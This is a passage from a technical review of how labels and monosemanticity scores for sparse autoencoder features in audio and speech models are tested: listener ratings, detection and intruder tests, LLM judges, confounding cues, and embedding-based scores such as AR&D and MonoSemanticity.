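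AudioSAE's pipeline would be unlikely to find labels as specific as the ones for "k" and "ing". The pipeline that produced those labels uses a newer model, clips of natural speech instead of spliced fragments, and a prompt that asks for phonetic detail. Because all three changed at once, it is unclear which made the labels more specific, but the natural clips and the phonetic prompt would be easy to add to an older pipeline.

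The "k" and "ing" labels both scored a perfect 1.0 when Gemini had to recognise further examples of each feature. Both labels were among the examples chosen for display, and each feature's score seems to be based on only about a dozen clips. A label for laughter scored 0.75. Across the layers tested, labels for speech features averaged 0.65 to 0.72, compared with 0.90 to 0.94 for text features, so clear phonetic labels are far from typical.

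A perfect score is also weak evidence that the feature responds to "k" and not to similar sounds. The wrong examples came from other features more or less at random, so most probably contained no sound like "k". Koriagin and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't cover similar sounds. Clips with "g", which differs from "k" only in voicing, would be a harder test of the label.

Mispronounced words would also test whether a feature follows the sound or the word. In L2-ARCTIC, annotators have marked where speakers replaced one phone with another. If a speaker says "g" where the word has a "k", a feature that follows the sound "k" should stay inactive, while one that follows the expected phone should respond. Gemini tends to transcribe the expected phone, so the comparison should use the annotators' transcripts instead.

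## Testing labels with listeners and held-out recordings

Researchers can check a model-written label in two ways. People can listen to a feature's clips and rate how well the label fits, or someone can use the label to predict which other recordings activate the feature. Three of the seven main audio studies collected ratings. Two tested predictions, and people made the predictions in only one of them.

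### Three rating studies

| | Wu and colleagues | Faisal and colleagues | Singh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | The researchers | Experts (number not given) | 80 participants |
| Sample | 120 neurons, ten from each layer of AST | 50 features | 400 features for each labelling method |
| Clips per label | Top 5 | Top clips, probably 4 | 3 |
| Task | Say from 1 to 5 whether the label describes most of the clips | Rate the label from 0 to 5 | Choose the best of five labels and rate confidence from 1 to 5 |
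| Mean score | Summaries 3.49, caption matching 3.24, CLAP matching 2.73 | Features 4.29, raw activations 2.13 | Essentia 3.96, Gemini 3.19 |

Wu and colleagues first recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The workers' descriptions were poor despite instructions and examples, probably because the qualities that several sounds share are hard to put into words. The researchers therefore did the ratings themselves and published them with the clips.

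Llama-2's summaries, filtered to remove points that also appeared in its summaries of the weakest clips, scored 0.25 higher than caption matching. In the earlier test on output neurons, caption matching had done much better than labels based on summaries. The 0.25 lead is small, though. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1 (the paper doesn't report it), the 95% margin on a difference between two independent sets of 120 ratings would also be about 0.25. Summaries also look different from one-phrase labels, so the raters could tell which kind of method produced each one. CLAP matching was more clearly weak, with an average of 2.73, below the midpoint of the scale.

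The gap that Faisal and colleagues found between features and raw activations is far too large to be chance, but the comparison probably favours the features. The 50 rated features came from the 5,000 with the highest monosemanticity scores in a much larger dictionary. A layer of Qwen2-Audio has only 4,096 neurons, so the same cut-off would remove none of them, and the experts were in effect comparing selected features with unselected neurons. The rating of 4.29 shows that the names of the selected features suit their top clips, but not what share of the whole dictionary has a good name.

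The experts also described the clips in their own words. Their descriptions matched the generated names much more closely for features than for raw activations (CLAP similarity of 0.84 against 0.47). This is useful evidence if the experts wrote their descriptions before seeing the generated names, but the paper doesn't report the order. Li, Liu and Wang (2026) avoided this problem in *Do Music Generative Models Understand Musical Qualities?* by having a professional music producer describe features from Singh and colleagues' MusicGen dictionary without seeing Gemini's captions. The producer largely agreed with Gemini, but the study used only one listener, so it can't measure how much listeners differ.

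In the study by Singh and colleagues, 40 people judged Essentia's labels and another 40 judged Gemini's. Each person judged ten features, and each feature had only one rater, so nobody can calculate how often two listeners would choose the same label. The two groups might also differ in how readily they express confidence.

The more basic problem is that a listener's confidence in a label doesn't show that the label is accurate. All five options appear to have been candidate labels for the feature, so none was included as a wrong answer. A listener can be confident that three clips are "electronic" even if the feature responds only to one particular synthesiser sound. Essentia's vocabularies contain many broad genres and moods, which are easy to recognise. The study therefore shows that listeners were more confident in Essentia's tags, but not that the tags identify features better.

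### Why ratings tend to be too high

Raters in all three studies heard only clips that activate the feature. Their ratings are therefore similar to purity, which a broader label can never lower. If five clips all contain a voice, the label "speech" describes all of them and deserves the top rating, even if most clips that don't activate the feature also contain a voice.

One remedy is to mix in wrong labels. The listener hears a feature's clips and sees two labels in random order, one written for that feature and one for a feature chosen at random. A listener who guesses will be right half the time. In a collection of speech, the label "speech" would be picked little more than half the time, because the other label would usually fit the clips as well. Faisal and colleagues used names based on random clips in their FSD50K test, but they didn't have the experts rate them. Those ratings would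 have shown how high a score an uninformative name gets.

In a separate test of steered music, Singh and colleagues used an unsteered clip and a randomly steered clip as controls. Ten listeners matched the target sound to the steered clip in 66 of 100 cases and to each control in 17.

The clips were also the strongest, or nearly the strongest, examples of each feature. In language models, such examples are the easiest to interpret. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, tested people on features of a small language model, SmolLM2. They divided each feature's activations into ten equal groups by strength. Accuracy was 78% on the strongest groups and 65% on average. If audio features behave similarly, ratings of the top three to five clips will overstate how well a label fits the feature's other activations.

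### Predicting activity from the label

A prediction test checks whether the label is good enough to tell active clips from inactive ones. The idea comes from Bills and colleagues' work on language models, and audio researchers adopted it in a simpler form called detection. Vision researchers had earlier used a similar test without labels. According to Paulo and Belrose, Borowski and colleagues (2020) showed people pairs of images and asked which one strongly activated part of an image model.

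The usual score is balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on active and inactive clips. Suppose a listener reads the label "whispering" and hears 20 clips that activate the feature and 20 that don't, in random order. The listener says yes to 16 of the active clips and no to 15 of the inactive ones:

balanced accuracy = (16/20 + 15/20) / 2 = (0.80 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.775

Someone who always says yes gets a balanced accuracy of (1 + 0) / 2, or 0.5, and so does someone who always says no. This matters when the groups differ in size. With 20 active clips and 180 inactive ones, someone who always says no would be correct 90% of the time but still get a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

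The score depends heavily on the inactive clips. For example, a feature that responds to one accent might be labelled "speech". If all the inactive clips are also speech, the label fits every clip and scores 0.5. If half of them are music, the listener correctly rejects those and the score rises to (1 + 0.5) / 2, or 0.75, although the label still leaves out the accent. Inactive clips that resemble the active ones, such as the same sentences in other accents, would make the test more informative.

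Koriagin and colleagues ran a detection test on CosyVoice3 in which even the weaker scoring examples came from the 20 tokens that activated each feature most strongly. The test therefore covers almost none of a feature's ordinary activity.

They report two scores, a ranking score and balanced accuracy, which can disagree. The label "Screaming, shouting, and heavy breathing" got a perfect ranking score because every clip of the feature was rated higher than all the other clips. Its balanced accuracy was 0.917 because at least one clip fell on the wrong side of the cut-off of 5 out of 10. The ranking score is less affected by a judge who is consistently too strict or too generous. Balanced accuracy better reflects whether a user could read the label and decide whether each clip fits it.

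### Finding the intruder

An intruder test needs no label. The listener hears several clips that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and picks the odd one out. Paulo and Belrose trace the idea to Chang and colleagues, who used it in 2009 to evaluate topic models, which sort words into themes. Participants saw several words from one theme and one intruder. If they couldn't spot the intruder, the theme probably made little sense to people. Subramanian and colleagues later used the test on sparse word vectors.

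Paulo and Belrose adapted the intruder test to sparse features. Participants see four passages that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and pick the odd one out, so guessing gives 20% accuracy. Paulo and Belrose were the human participants themselves. Across 56 features, a third scored above 80% and one in seven scored below 30%.

A feature can pass the intruder test even if no word exists for its sound, which makes the test useful for audio. The test also separates two possible causes of a poor rating. If listeners can find the intruder but can't predict the feature's activity from its label, the feature is coherent and the label is bad. If they can't find the intruder either, the feature may be polysemantic, or it may respond to something people don't notice.

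Suppose a listener completes 50 five-clip trials for one feature and finds the intruder in 30, or 60%. The 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) = 0.136

or about 14 points. The feature's true rate is probably between 46% and 74%, well above the 20% expected from guessing. The listener can therefore be sure that the clips share something audible, but not whether the feature is mediocre or good.

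A variation of the intruder test could help with features that follow a quantity such as loudness. All five passages activate the feature, but the intruder does so at a different strength from the other four. If the feature only marks whether a sound is present, the intruder should be hard to find. When Paulo and Belrose tried this on text with Llama 3.1 70B, the model found a weak intruder among very strong examples 51% of the time, but a strong intruder among weak ones only 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing. They conclude that most of the features can't be both monosemantic and simply on or off. None of the main audio studies has tried this variation, although pitch and loudness would be natural cases for it.

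### The most complete audio test

Diwan and colleagues combined these methods in October 2026. They sampled 500 features from layer 19 of Qwen3-TTS and compared them with two controls from the same layer: random directions, and principal components, which are the directions along which the model's vectors vary most. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote a label for each after hearing five recordings that strongly activated it and five that didn't. It then did three tests:

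- Intruder: Gemini heard ten active recordings and one inactive one, and had to find the inactive one. It had five attempts per feature.
- Prediction: Gemini used the label to classify ten active and ten inactive recordings that it had not heard when writing the label.
- Stability: Gemini wrote the label again, once from the same recordings and once from new ones. Each new label scored 1 if it meant the same as the original, 0.5 if it overlapped and 0 otherwise.

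To pass, a feature needed at least three of five intruders, a prediction accuracy of 0.75 and a stability of 0.5.

| | Intruder | Prediction | Stability | Passed all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.38 | – |
| Principal components | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 1 of 500 |
| Random directions | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 17 of 500 |
| Sparse features | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 92 of 500 |
| Sparse features, labels shuffled | – | 0.50 | – | – |
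| Sparse features, random recordings | 0.10 | 0.50 | – | – |

When each feature got another feature's label, prediction fell to chance, so Gemini needed the right label to recognise active recordings.

The random directions are the more revealing control, because sparse features beat them by only 0.03 on prediction but by much more on the intruder test. A study that reported prediction alone would have found almost no benefit from the sparse autoencoder. For example, a random direction might separate mostly male voices from mostly female ones. The label "male voice" would then predict its activity fairly well, even if the ten active recordings had little else in common.

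By guessing, the probability of finding three or more intruders in five attempts is 0.65%, and the probability of classifying at least 15 of 20 recordings correctly is 2.1%. If the tests are independent, fewer than one of 500 random directions should pass both, yet 17 passed all three tests. Some random directions in Qwen3-TTS, like those in BERT, evidently give their highest scores to similar inputs. In the extended test of all 3,583 features with enough recordings, 684 passed. At the earlier pass rate for random directions, about 120 of 3,583 would have passed. The comparison is inexact because Diwan and colleagues took each feature's peak over a recording but averaged the random directions over time.

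The stability figure for guessing assumes that Gemini would choose each of its four verdicts (same, overlapping, different and unclear) equally often. It is not a true baseline, because Gemini would usually judge two unrelated labels different, and the principal components scored well below the guessing figure. Even the 684 passing features averaged only 0.66 when Gemini relabelled them from new recordings, so a passing feature often got a partly different label.

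### How people did on the same labels

Diwan and colleagues then gave the prediction test to workers on Mechanical Turk, using 50 features that had passed and 50 that had failed. For each feature, workers heard five recordings that activated it and five that did not, and said whether the label matched each one. Two or three people judged each recording. Workers were correct 64.4% of the time for the features that had passed and 51.0% for those that had failed.

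This task needs only a yes or no, unlike the descriptions that Wu and colleagues had asked for, and the crowd's answers were good enough to separate the two groups. The automatic tests therefore do select labels that mean something to people. But 64.4% is low, given that each of these labels had scored at least 75% with Gemini. Selection probably explains part of the drop, because some labels pass partly by luck on one set of 20 recordings and would do worse on a new set even with the same judge. Some workers may also have been careless, and Gemini may detect differences that people miss.

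The 50 failures were a random sample of all the failures, so we can estimate people's accuracy on an average feature. With 18.4% of features passing and 81.6% failing, the expected accuracy is 0.184 × 64.4 + 0.816 × 51.0, or about 53.5%. For most features of this dictionary, people who read the label could hardly tell active recordings from inactive ones. This result is much less favourable than the average rating of 4.29 out of 5, but the two results come from different tests, models and selections of features. The prediction test was also fairly easy in one respect, because the feature was unusually strong on the active recordings (more than two standard deviations above its average nonzero value).

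### Can a model replace the listeners?

For text, models and people agree well. In *C²R* (2026), three people repeated the labelling and prediction steps for 30 features of the language model Gemma-2-2B. GPT-5-mini agreed with them on 97.3% of predictions, and its scores for the features correlated with theirs at 0.74. Much of the 97.3% agreement could come from passages where the feature is obviously inactive, so the correlation is the safer measure. On Paulo and Belrose's intruder test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores correlated with human scores at 0.85. People scored most features higher than Claude did, which suggests that Claude wasn't relying on patterns too obscure for a person to find.

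The evidence for audio is weaker. The developers of a text-to-speech system, in the *Fish Audio S2 Technical Report* (2026), compared Gemini 3 Pro with professional annotators on 200 clips. Neither side knew which system had produced a clip. When judging whether a sound event was present, Gemini agreed with the annotators 76.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.47. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

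κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

These figures imply that chance alone would produce about 55% agreement. Gemini's agreement was roughly halfway between that level and 100%.

A judge with this error rate would give good labels low scores. Suppose it misjudges 24% of clips whatever the label. A perfect label would score 76%, barely above the 75% pass mark that Diwan and colleagues set for prediction. A label that let a perfect judge classify 80% of clips correctly would score about 66% and fail. Diwan and colleagues used a different Gemini model as their judge, so its error rate may be higher or lower.

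A judge's errors also affect some kinds of feature more than others. Of the 92 features that passed in the first sample, 72 describe a type of voice, such as male narration. Diwan and colleagues also grouped the speakers in each feature's active recordings by how similar their voices were. Features with at most five groups of voices made up 19.5% of those tested, and about 62% of them passed, compared with 9% of the rest. A voice-cloning model may well need many features for timbre, but Diwan and colleagues also suggest that Gemini can hear, describe and check timbre more easily than other properties. A feature for rising pitch could be monosemantic and still fail, since a recent Gemini model was close to guessing when asked whether pitch rose or fell.

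The safest way to use a model is probably to have it screen thousands of features, then have people check a random sample of both the features it accepts and those it rejects. Checking the rejected features shows how many good ones the model rejects. Using different models to write and judge the labels would also help.

### Clips that give the answer away

A judge can do well for reasons unrelated to the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines this in fuzzing, a version of the prediction test for text. The judge sees a passage with certain words marked and says whether those words activate the feature. In active passages the marks show where the feature responds, but in inactive passages the researchers have to invent them, so the number or position of the marks may reveal the answer.

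The remedy is to copy the marks from an active passage onto an inactive passage of the same length. This change raised the balanced accuracy of one judge, Gemma 3 27B, by 0.028 on features of GPT-2, but hardly affected another judge's. The odd marks had therefore led Gemma to accept some inactive passages, rather than helping it reject them.

In audio, joins and clip length can reveal which clips are active. If the active clips are spliced together from short fragments, as in AudioSAE's labelling pipeline, and the inactive clips are continuous, listeners can tell them apart by the joins alone. Length becomes a cue when a feature's score for a recording is its peak activation, as in Diwan and colleagues. A feature for "s" is then inactive only in recordings with no "s" at all, most of which will be very short, so a listener could find the intruder by choosing the shortest clip.

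Qwen3-TTS's test recordings came from audiobooks, podcasts, interviews and other collections. If all ten active clips are audiobooks and the intruder is a podcast, listeners may identify the intruder by its microphone or background noise, even if the feature follows something about the narrator's voice. Shuffling the labels doesn't detect this problem, because a wrong label fails whether or not the right one depends on recording quality. Replacing every clip with a random one doesn't detect it either, because that also removes the difference between collections. A better control is to take the inactive clips from the same collection as the active ones, with similar length and loudness and, where possible, the same speakers.

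### How many trials, and how many features

With only five intruder trials per feature, a 60% success rate is a very imprecise estimate for that feature. The exact 95% interval for three successes in five trials is 15% to 95%. Diwan and colleagues require at least three successes, which is reasonable for ruling out guesswork, since two would happen by luck almost 7% of the time. But five trials are too few to rank the features that pass. The average over 500 features is much more precise because it uses 2,500 trials.

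*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a model that predicts protein structure, gave a judge 24 to 54 trials per feature, each with one intruder among five items. It counted a feature as interpretable only if the judge found at least half of the intruders. Even with 24 trials, guessing would reach that level for no more than one feature in a thousand. The usual 5% threshold is too loose for testing many features, because about 200 of 4,096 meaningless features would pass by chance.

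The prediction test needs similar numbers. In the example with 20 active and 20 inactive clips, the balanced accuracy of 0.775 has a margin of error of about ±0.13. That is precise enough to show that the label does better than guessing, but not to choose between two decent labels. The margin is valid only if the clips are independent, so each should come from a different speaker or recording.

The right balance between the number of features tested and the number of clips per feature depends on what the test is for. If three people each hear 40 ten-second clips for each of 100 features, the listening takes 33 hours in total. The same time would cover 400 features with ten clips each. Ten clips give little information about any single feature, but covering more features gives a better estimate of the average quality of a dictionary's labels, because features differ so much from one another.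 Using 40 clips is worth the time when someone intends to rely on a particular feature, such as one for detecting laughter.

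## Scoring how monosemantic a feature is

How well a label predicts a feature's activity does not show whether the feature is monosemantic. A feature can respond to only one thing and still have a poor label. AudioSAE's feature for the syllable "ba", which the pipeline labelled "a man is speaking", may be an example. A polysemantic feature can also have an accurate label. If a feature responds to both sirens and guitars, the label "sirens or guitars" predicts its activity perfectly.

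Monosemanticity scores don't use the feature's label. Most measure how similar the recordings that activate a feature are, so the result depends on how similarity is defined. Researchers have defined it using vectors from another model, lists of concepts, groups of captions and the dictionary's own features.

### AR&D's score

Faisal and colleagues take the four clips that best represent a feature and the four that represent it least, and turn all eight into vectors with CLAP. E_H is the average cosine similarity between the top clips, and E_L is the average between the bottom clips. The spreads of the similarities in the two sets are σ_H and σ_L. The score is

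m = (E_H − E_L) / √((σ_H² + σ_L²) / 2)

with a tiny constant added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. A high score means that the top clips resemble one another much more than the bottom clips do, relative to how much the similarities vary.

Suppose the average similarities are 0.7 and 0.2, with spreads of 0.05 and 0.06. The denominator is then 0.055 and the score is about 9. If both spreads were 0.2, the score would be 2.5, although the clips would be just as similar on average. A high score doesn't require very similar clips, since averages of 0.35 and 0.2 with spreads of 0.015 give a score of 10.

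The spread therefore matters a lot, but four clips make only six pairs, too few to estimate it well. Even if the six similarities in each set were independent and normally distributed, the 95% range for the estimated combined spread would be 0.57 to 1.43 times its true value. This error alone could give a feature with a true score of 5 a score anywhere from 3.5 to 8.8. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because each clip appears in three of the six pairs. Using 20 clips would give 190 pairs and a much steadier score.

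The bottom clips add further noise because so many clips tie at zero. If the software breaks these ties by file order, nearly every feature gets the same four bottom clips. E_L is then almost constant, so the comparison with the "least representative" clips adds little information about the feature.

### AR&D's results by layer and dictionary size

Faisal and colleagues report the highest scores in each setting, not averages. The columns give the dictionary's size as a multiple of the layer's width.

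| Layer of Qwen2-Audio | 4 times | 8 times | 16 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.86 | 7.01 | 7.06 |
| 16 | 7.34 | 7.85 | 7.89 |
| 26 | 9.17 | 9.31 | 9.33 |

The paper's main results contradict the table above. They give scores of 9.17 for layer 5, 9.31 for layer 16 and 9.33 for layer 26, supposedly all for the middle dictionary size. These are the table's three values for layer 26, so someone probably copied the wrong numbers. If the table is correct, the scores for layers 5 and 16 are 7.01 and 7.85, and depth matters much more than the main results suggest.

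Dictionary size seems to matter little. Increasing the dictionary from 4 to 16 times the layer's width raises the highest score by 0.16 to 0.55. Some increase is likely even if the features are no better, because the highest of 65,536 noisy scores will usually exceed the highest of 16,384.

To see how much chance can contribute, Faisal and colleagues replaced each feature's top clips with random ones. The highest score was still 2.13, above the 1.14 for raw activations. A score of 9 is clearly higher. But the highest scores come from features whose spread happened to be underestimated as well as from the cleanest ones, and they don't measure the other 32,000 or so features in the dictionary.

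The rule for choosing clips affected the score more than the dictionary size did. The highest score was 4.76 with mean activation, 5.28 with active share and over 9 with their product. CLAP produces one vector per clip, so it can be better at representing sounds that fill the clip than brief ones. Because the product rule favours sustained sounds, it may raise the score by selecting clips that suit CLAP, without the feature being any more monosemantic.

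### Similarity weighted by activation

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, proposed a score that uses every image in the probing set instead of a few extremes. They first rescale a feature's activations so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. If a_n is the rescaled activation on image n, and s_nm is the cosine similarity between images n and m in a separate image model, the MonoSemanticity score is

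MS = Σ a_n a_m s_nm / Σ a_n a_m

where both sums run over all pairs of different images. A pair counts fully only if both images activate the feature strongly.

The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of the sum of the weights. It can't be the formula used for the results, because it would give a feature fully active on 100 of 50,000 images a score of at most 0.000004, and the published scores go up to 1. *MonoLoss* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives the weighted average shown above.

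The same formula works for audio clips. Suppose a feature has rescaled activations of 1 and 0.8 on two barks and 0.1 on a clip of rain. The barks have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.2 to the rain. The score is (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.08 × 0.2) / (0.8 + 0.1 + 0.08), or 0.77. Including the rain clip lowers the score only from 0.9 to 0.77 because the feature responds to it weakly.

Many faint responses do affect the score. If the feature also activates at 0.1 on 99 more clips, all with a similarity of 0.2 to each other and to the barks, the score falls to 0.21. These clips would barely change AR&D's score, because they would mostly fall outside the top four. Unlike AR&D's score, this measure can therefore be low for a feature that looks clean at the top of its range, which is an advantage for learning what the feature does most of the time.

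Comparing all pairs sounds expensive. AR&D's probing set of 118,356 clips has about 7 billion pairs. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues showed that the exact score requires only one pass through the data. If h_n is the vector of clip n, scaled to length 1, the computer adds up three quantities:

u = Σ a_n, v = Σ a_n², w = Σ a_n h_n

and then calculates

MS = (‖w‖² − v) / (u² − v)

This works because squaring a sum produces every pairwise product, plus the product of each term with itself, which v removes. On 65,536 images, the calculation took 1.2 seconds instead of 25 minutes.

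Pach and colleagues also compared the score with human judgement. For each of 1,000 pairs of units, workers on Mechanical Turk saw the 16 images that most strongly activated each unit and chose the set that looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". The majority agreed with the score for 79% of pairs. Agreement was 56% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and at least 93% when they differed by more than 0.5. The score can therefore distinguish units whose scores are far apart, but small differences mean little. Because workers saw only the top 16 images for each unit, the comparison doesn't test how well the score handles weak activations. None of the main audio studies includes a comparable test with listeners.

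### How the embedding sets the result

Both scores depend on the model that supplies the vectors. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) reports that the average similarity between images was 0.07 in DINOv3, 0.33 in BLIP2 and 0.52 in CLIP. CLIP places all images in a fairly narrow part of its space, so even unrelated images have similar vectors and every feature gets a high score.

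The results of Pach and colleagues show the size of this effect. Features in one of their dictionaries averaged 0.23 with vectors from DINOv2 and 0.62 with vectors from CLIP. The original neurons averaged 0.01 and 0.48, close to what one would expect for random images. Subtracting this background level s₀ makes the scores easier to compare:

corrected score = (MS − s₀) / (1 − s₀)

With 0.01 and 0.48 as the background levels, the corrected averages are 0.22 and 0.27. Most of the gap between the two models disappears.

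No correction can restore a distinction that the vectors don't contain. According to *SPARCLE* (2026), CLAP learns from captions, tags and descriptions, not exact transcripts, and it matches the text with the whole clip. *GLAP* (2025) reports that existing CLAP models do badly even at keyword spotting, which is recognising a particular spoken word. A model that does badly on whole words is unlikely to capture a single phone.

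Suppose a feature responds only to "s", and its top clips contain a newsreader, a child in a playground, a phone call and a lecture. An embedding that ignores phones represents these as four different recordings of speech. If the probing set contains only speech, the bottom clips are about as similar to each other as the top ones, so AR&D's score is close to zero and the clean "s" feature looks mixed. If the probing set also contains engines, music and rain, the score is high because the top clips all contain speech, and a feature that responds to "s", "m" and "o" would get the same score. In both cases, the score doesn't show whether the feature responds to one phone.

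The opposite error is also likely. A feature active on several unrelated phones, but only in one actor's voice, would have very similar top clips and a high score. This feature is monosemantic if features are classified by voice but not if they are classified by phone, and the choice of embedding implicitly determines which classification the score uses.

Filus and Pokuciński compare images using the dictionary's own features instead of outside embeddings. They describe each image by the set of features active on it, counting a feature as active if it exceeds its average activation in the training data. The similarity of two images is the number of active features they share, divided by the number active on either. If two images have 50 active features each and share 30, their similarity is 30/70, or 0.43. A feature's score is the average similarity over pairs of images that activate it,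 estimated from at most 1,000 random pairs. They call this the Tversky Monosemanticity Score, after the psychologist whose theory of similarity inspired it.

For DINOv3, whose vectors are the least crowded, this score correlated above 0.75 with the MonoSemanticity score in 16 of 18 dictionaries. It could be useful for speech because researchers could compute it for single frames, for which CLAP isn't useful. Two frames of "m" would presumably share several features. But frames with the same speaker or background noise would also share features, so the pairs should come from different recordings.

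The score also depends on the dictionary being evaluated. If no feature in the dictionary separates barks from trumpets, frames of both will have similar sets of active features, and a feature that responds to both will look monosemantic.

### Separability across a list of concepts

Where a list of concepts is available, researchers can compare a feature's activations on each one. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, did this for language models using the Jensen-Shannon distance, a measure of how different several probability distributions are. For k concepts, let f₁ to f_k be the distributions of the feature's activation on each concept. Their average is M, and H is entropy, which measures in bits how spread out a distribution is. The score is

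S = √( [H(M) − (H(f₁) + … + H(f_k)) / k] / log₂ k )

S is 0 if the feature behaves identically on all concepts and 1 if its distributions for different concepts don't overlap at all. Suppose a feature is either on or off, and is on for 80% of "m" frames and 20% of "n" frames. The average distribution is half on and half off, so its entropy is 1 bit, while the distributions for "m" and "n" each have an entropy of 0.72 bits. S is then √(1 − 0.72), or about 0.53.

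In the language model Gemma-2-2B, the average score for parts of speech was 0.54 with a dictionary of about 16,000 features and 0.60 with one of about 65,000, compared with 0.34 for the neurons.

The score measures how well a feature's activation distinguishes the concepts, not whether the feature responds to only one of them. A feature with an activation of 1 on every "m", 2 on every "n" and so on through all 39 phones would get a perfect score of 1. Fereidouni and colleagues accept this consequence and hold that a unit that responds to several concepts may still count as monosemantic if its activation levels distinguish them. This definition is much looser than one that requires a feature to respond to a single concept.

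A feature that is always on for "m" and off for the other 38 phones would score only 0.18 if inactive frames count as zeros, because its distributions on those 38 phones are identical. Fereidouni and colleagues handle such features with a separate rule that sets the score to 1 whenever all of a feature's activations belong to one concept. But under this rule, one stray activation on "n" could drop the score from 1 to about 0.18. The rule also gives a perfect score to a feature that is active only once in the dataset. Wider dictionaries tend to have more features that are rarely active, so the rule could explain part of the rise from 0.54 to 0.60.

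### AND's caption clusters

Wu and colleagues use captions to decide whether a neuron is "interpretable". They split SALMONN's captions of the ESC-50 clips into sentences and sort the sentences into 11 clusters by meaning. One cluster is mostly about alarms, bells and other repetitive high-pitched sounds, and another is about engines and traffic. A caption belongs to every cluster that contains any of its sentences. A neuron counts as interpretable if at least four of its top five captions belong to the same cluster.

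The paper's pseudo-code gives a much stricter rule, requiring all five captions to share at least four clusters. The rule in the text is more plausible, because the researchers also tried thresholds of 8 out of 10 clips and 16 out of 20, which keep the same four-in-five proportion.

The rule is easier to pass than it sounds, because a detailed caption can belong to several clusters. Suppose each caption belonged to four of the 11 clusters at random. Any one cluster would have about a 6% chance of containing at least four of five captions, so with 11 clusters, roughly half of all neurons would pass by chance. With three clusters per caption, about 21% would pass. Wu and colleagues don't report how many neurons pass with random clips, so the absolute percentages are hard to interpret.

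Comparisons between layers and models are safer, since chance affects them all similarly. In AST, which had supervised training throughout, the share of uninterpretable neurons falls from the early layers to the late ones. In the version of BEATs whose internal layers had only self-supervised training, the share is about the same in every layer. When all of BEATs is fine-tuned on ESC-50, the share falls in the later layers. The pattern is similar with 10 or 20 top clips. Wu and colleagues conclude that supervised training gradually narrows what neurons respond to, while self-supervised training encourages polysemantic neurons.

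The evidence for narrowing is fairly good, but it is less clear that self-supervised neurons are polysemantic. Training on ESC-50 pushes the later layers to separate classes such as dogs and sirens, which are what captions mention. A neuron in self-supervised BEATs might respond to one acoustic property and still count as uninterpretable because SALMONN never describes that property.

Wu and colleagues also count the adjectives in each neuron's description, but they interpret low counts inconsistently. The count falls in AST's later layers, which they take as a sign of narrower attention. It is lowest in self-supervised BEATs, which they take as a sign that the neurons are diverse. Few adjectives could mean either that a neuron responds to one simple thing or that its clips have nothing in common.

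When they repeated the experiment on GTZAN, a collection of music in ten genres, at most 20% of neurons in any layer were uninterpretable by the four-out-of-five rule. They attribute this to the simpler dataset. Captions of music clips often share phrases about instruments or melody whatever the neuron responds to, so the result probably reflects the recordings more than the neurons. The difference between AST and self-supervised BEATs reappeared when all five captions had to share a cluster.

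### From single features to a dictionary

Monosemanticity is a property of a single feature, but researchers usually want to compare whole dictionaries. A dictionary's highest score is a poor basis for comparison, because a perfect 1.00 may come from a feature that is active on only two nearly identical images. In one type of dictionary that Pach and colleagues trained on CLIP's last layer, the highest score rose from 0.82 to 1.00 as the dictionary grew from 1 to 64 times the layer's width. The average rose from 0.16 to 0.23 at 4 times the width and then fell to 0.13.

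Sparsity also raises the average score, but the dictionary then explains less of the variance in the model's vectors. With one active feature per image, the average score was 0.37 and the dictionary explained 31% of the variance. With 50 active features, the score was 0.07 and the dictionary explained 75%. Comparing scores between AR&D's dictionaries (k = 250) and AudioSAE's (k = 50) would therefore need to account for how much variance each dictionary explains.

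A plain average across features gives a feature that is active once an hour the same weight as one that is active in every sentence. Zhang and Wang (2026) argue in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that frequently and strongly active features should count for more. They measure a feature's dominance, which is its average share of the total activation on an input. They then have a language model read the feature's label and rank three examples, with low, medium and high activation, by how strongly they should activate the feature. Random guessing would get the order right one time in six.

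Across more than 600 dictionaries for language models, the most dominant quarter of features averaged 61.8% on this test and the rest averaged 64.1%. The gap was small overall but about six points for dictionaries that use the batch version of the top-k rule, as AudioSAE's do. Because the test uses a label, a low score could come from a poor label rather than a polysemantic feature. Zhang and Wang checked this by training dictionaries on artificial data with known concepts, which required no labels. The dominant features were again less likely to respond to only one concept.

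The plain average and the activation-weighted average could differ more for audio. For example, if 90 rare features score 0.8 and ten common features, which make up half of the total activation, score 0.3, the plain average is 0.75 but the weighted average is 0.55. Reporting both would show whether the model uses the high-scoring features most.

### Speech, sound events and music

For phone features, purity and recall from forced alignments are better than any score based on CLAP, because they directly test the distinction between phones. If there are no transcripts, an embedding trained on phonetics could substitute. *SCRAPS* (2023) describes a model that learns from speech recordings paired with phonetic transcriptions, much as CLAP learns from recordings paired with descriptions. It learns from whole utterances, though, so someone would first have to check that it can group short clips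 cut around a single phone. Features for voices or accents need a different embedding, such as one from a speaker-recognition model.

CLAP suits sound events much better because it mainly represents everyday sounds and music. The activation-weighted score is better than AR&D's here because it uses all the clips and doesn't depend on a spread estimated from six pairs. Using clips of equal length and correcting for background similarity would make it more reliable. It will still give low scores to features that respond to one property of many different sources, such as the pulsing shared by a bleat and a laugh.

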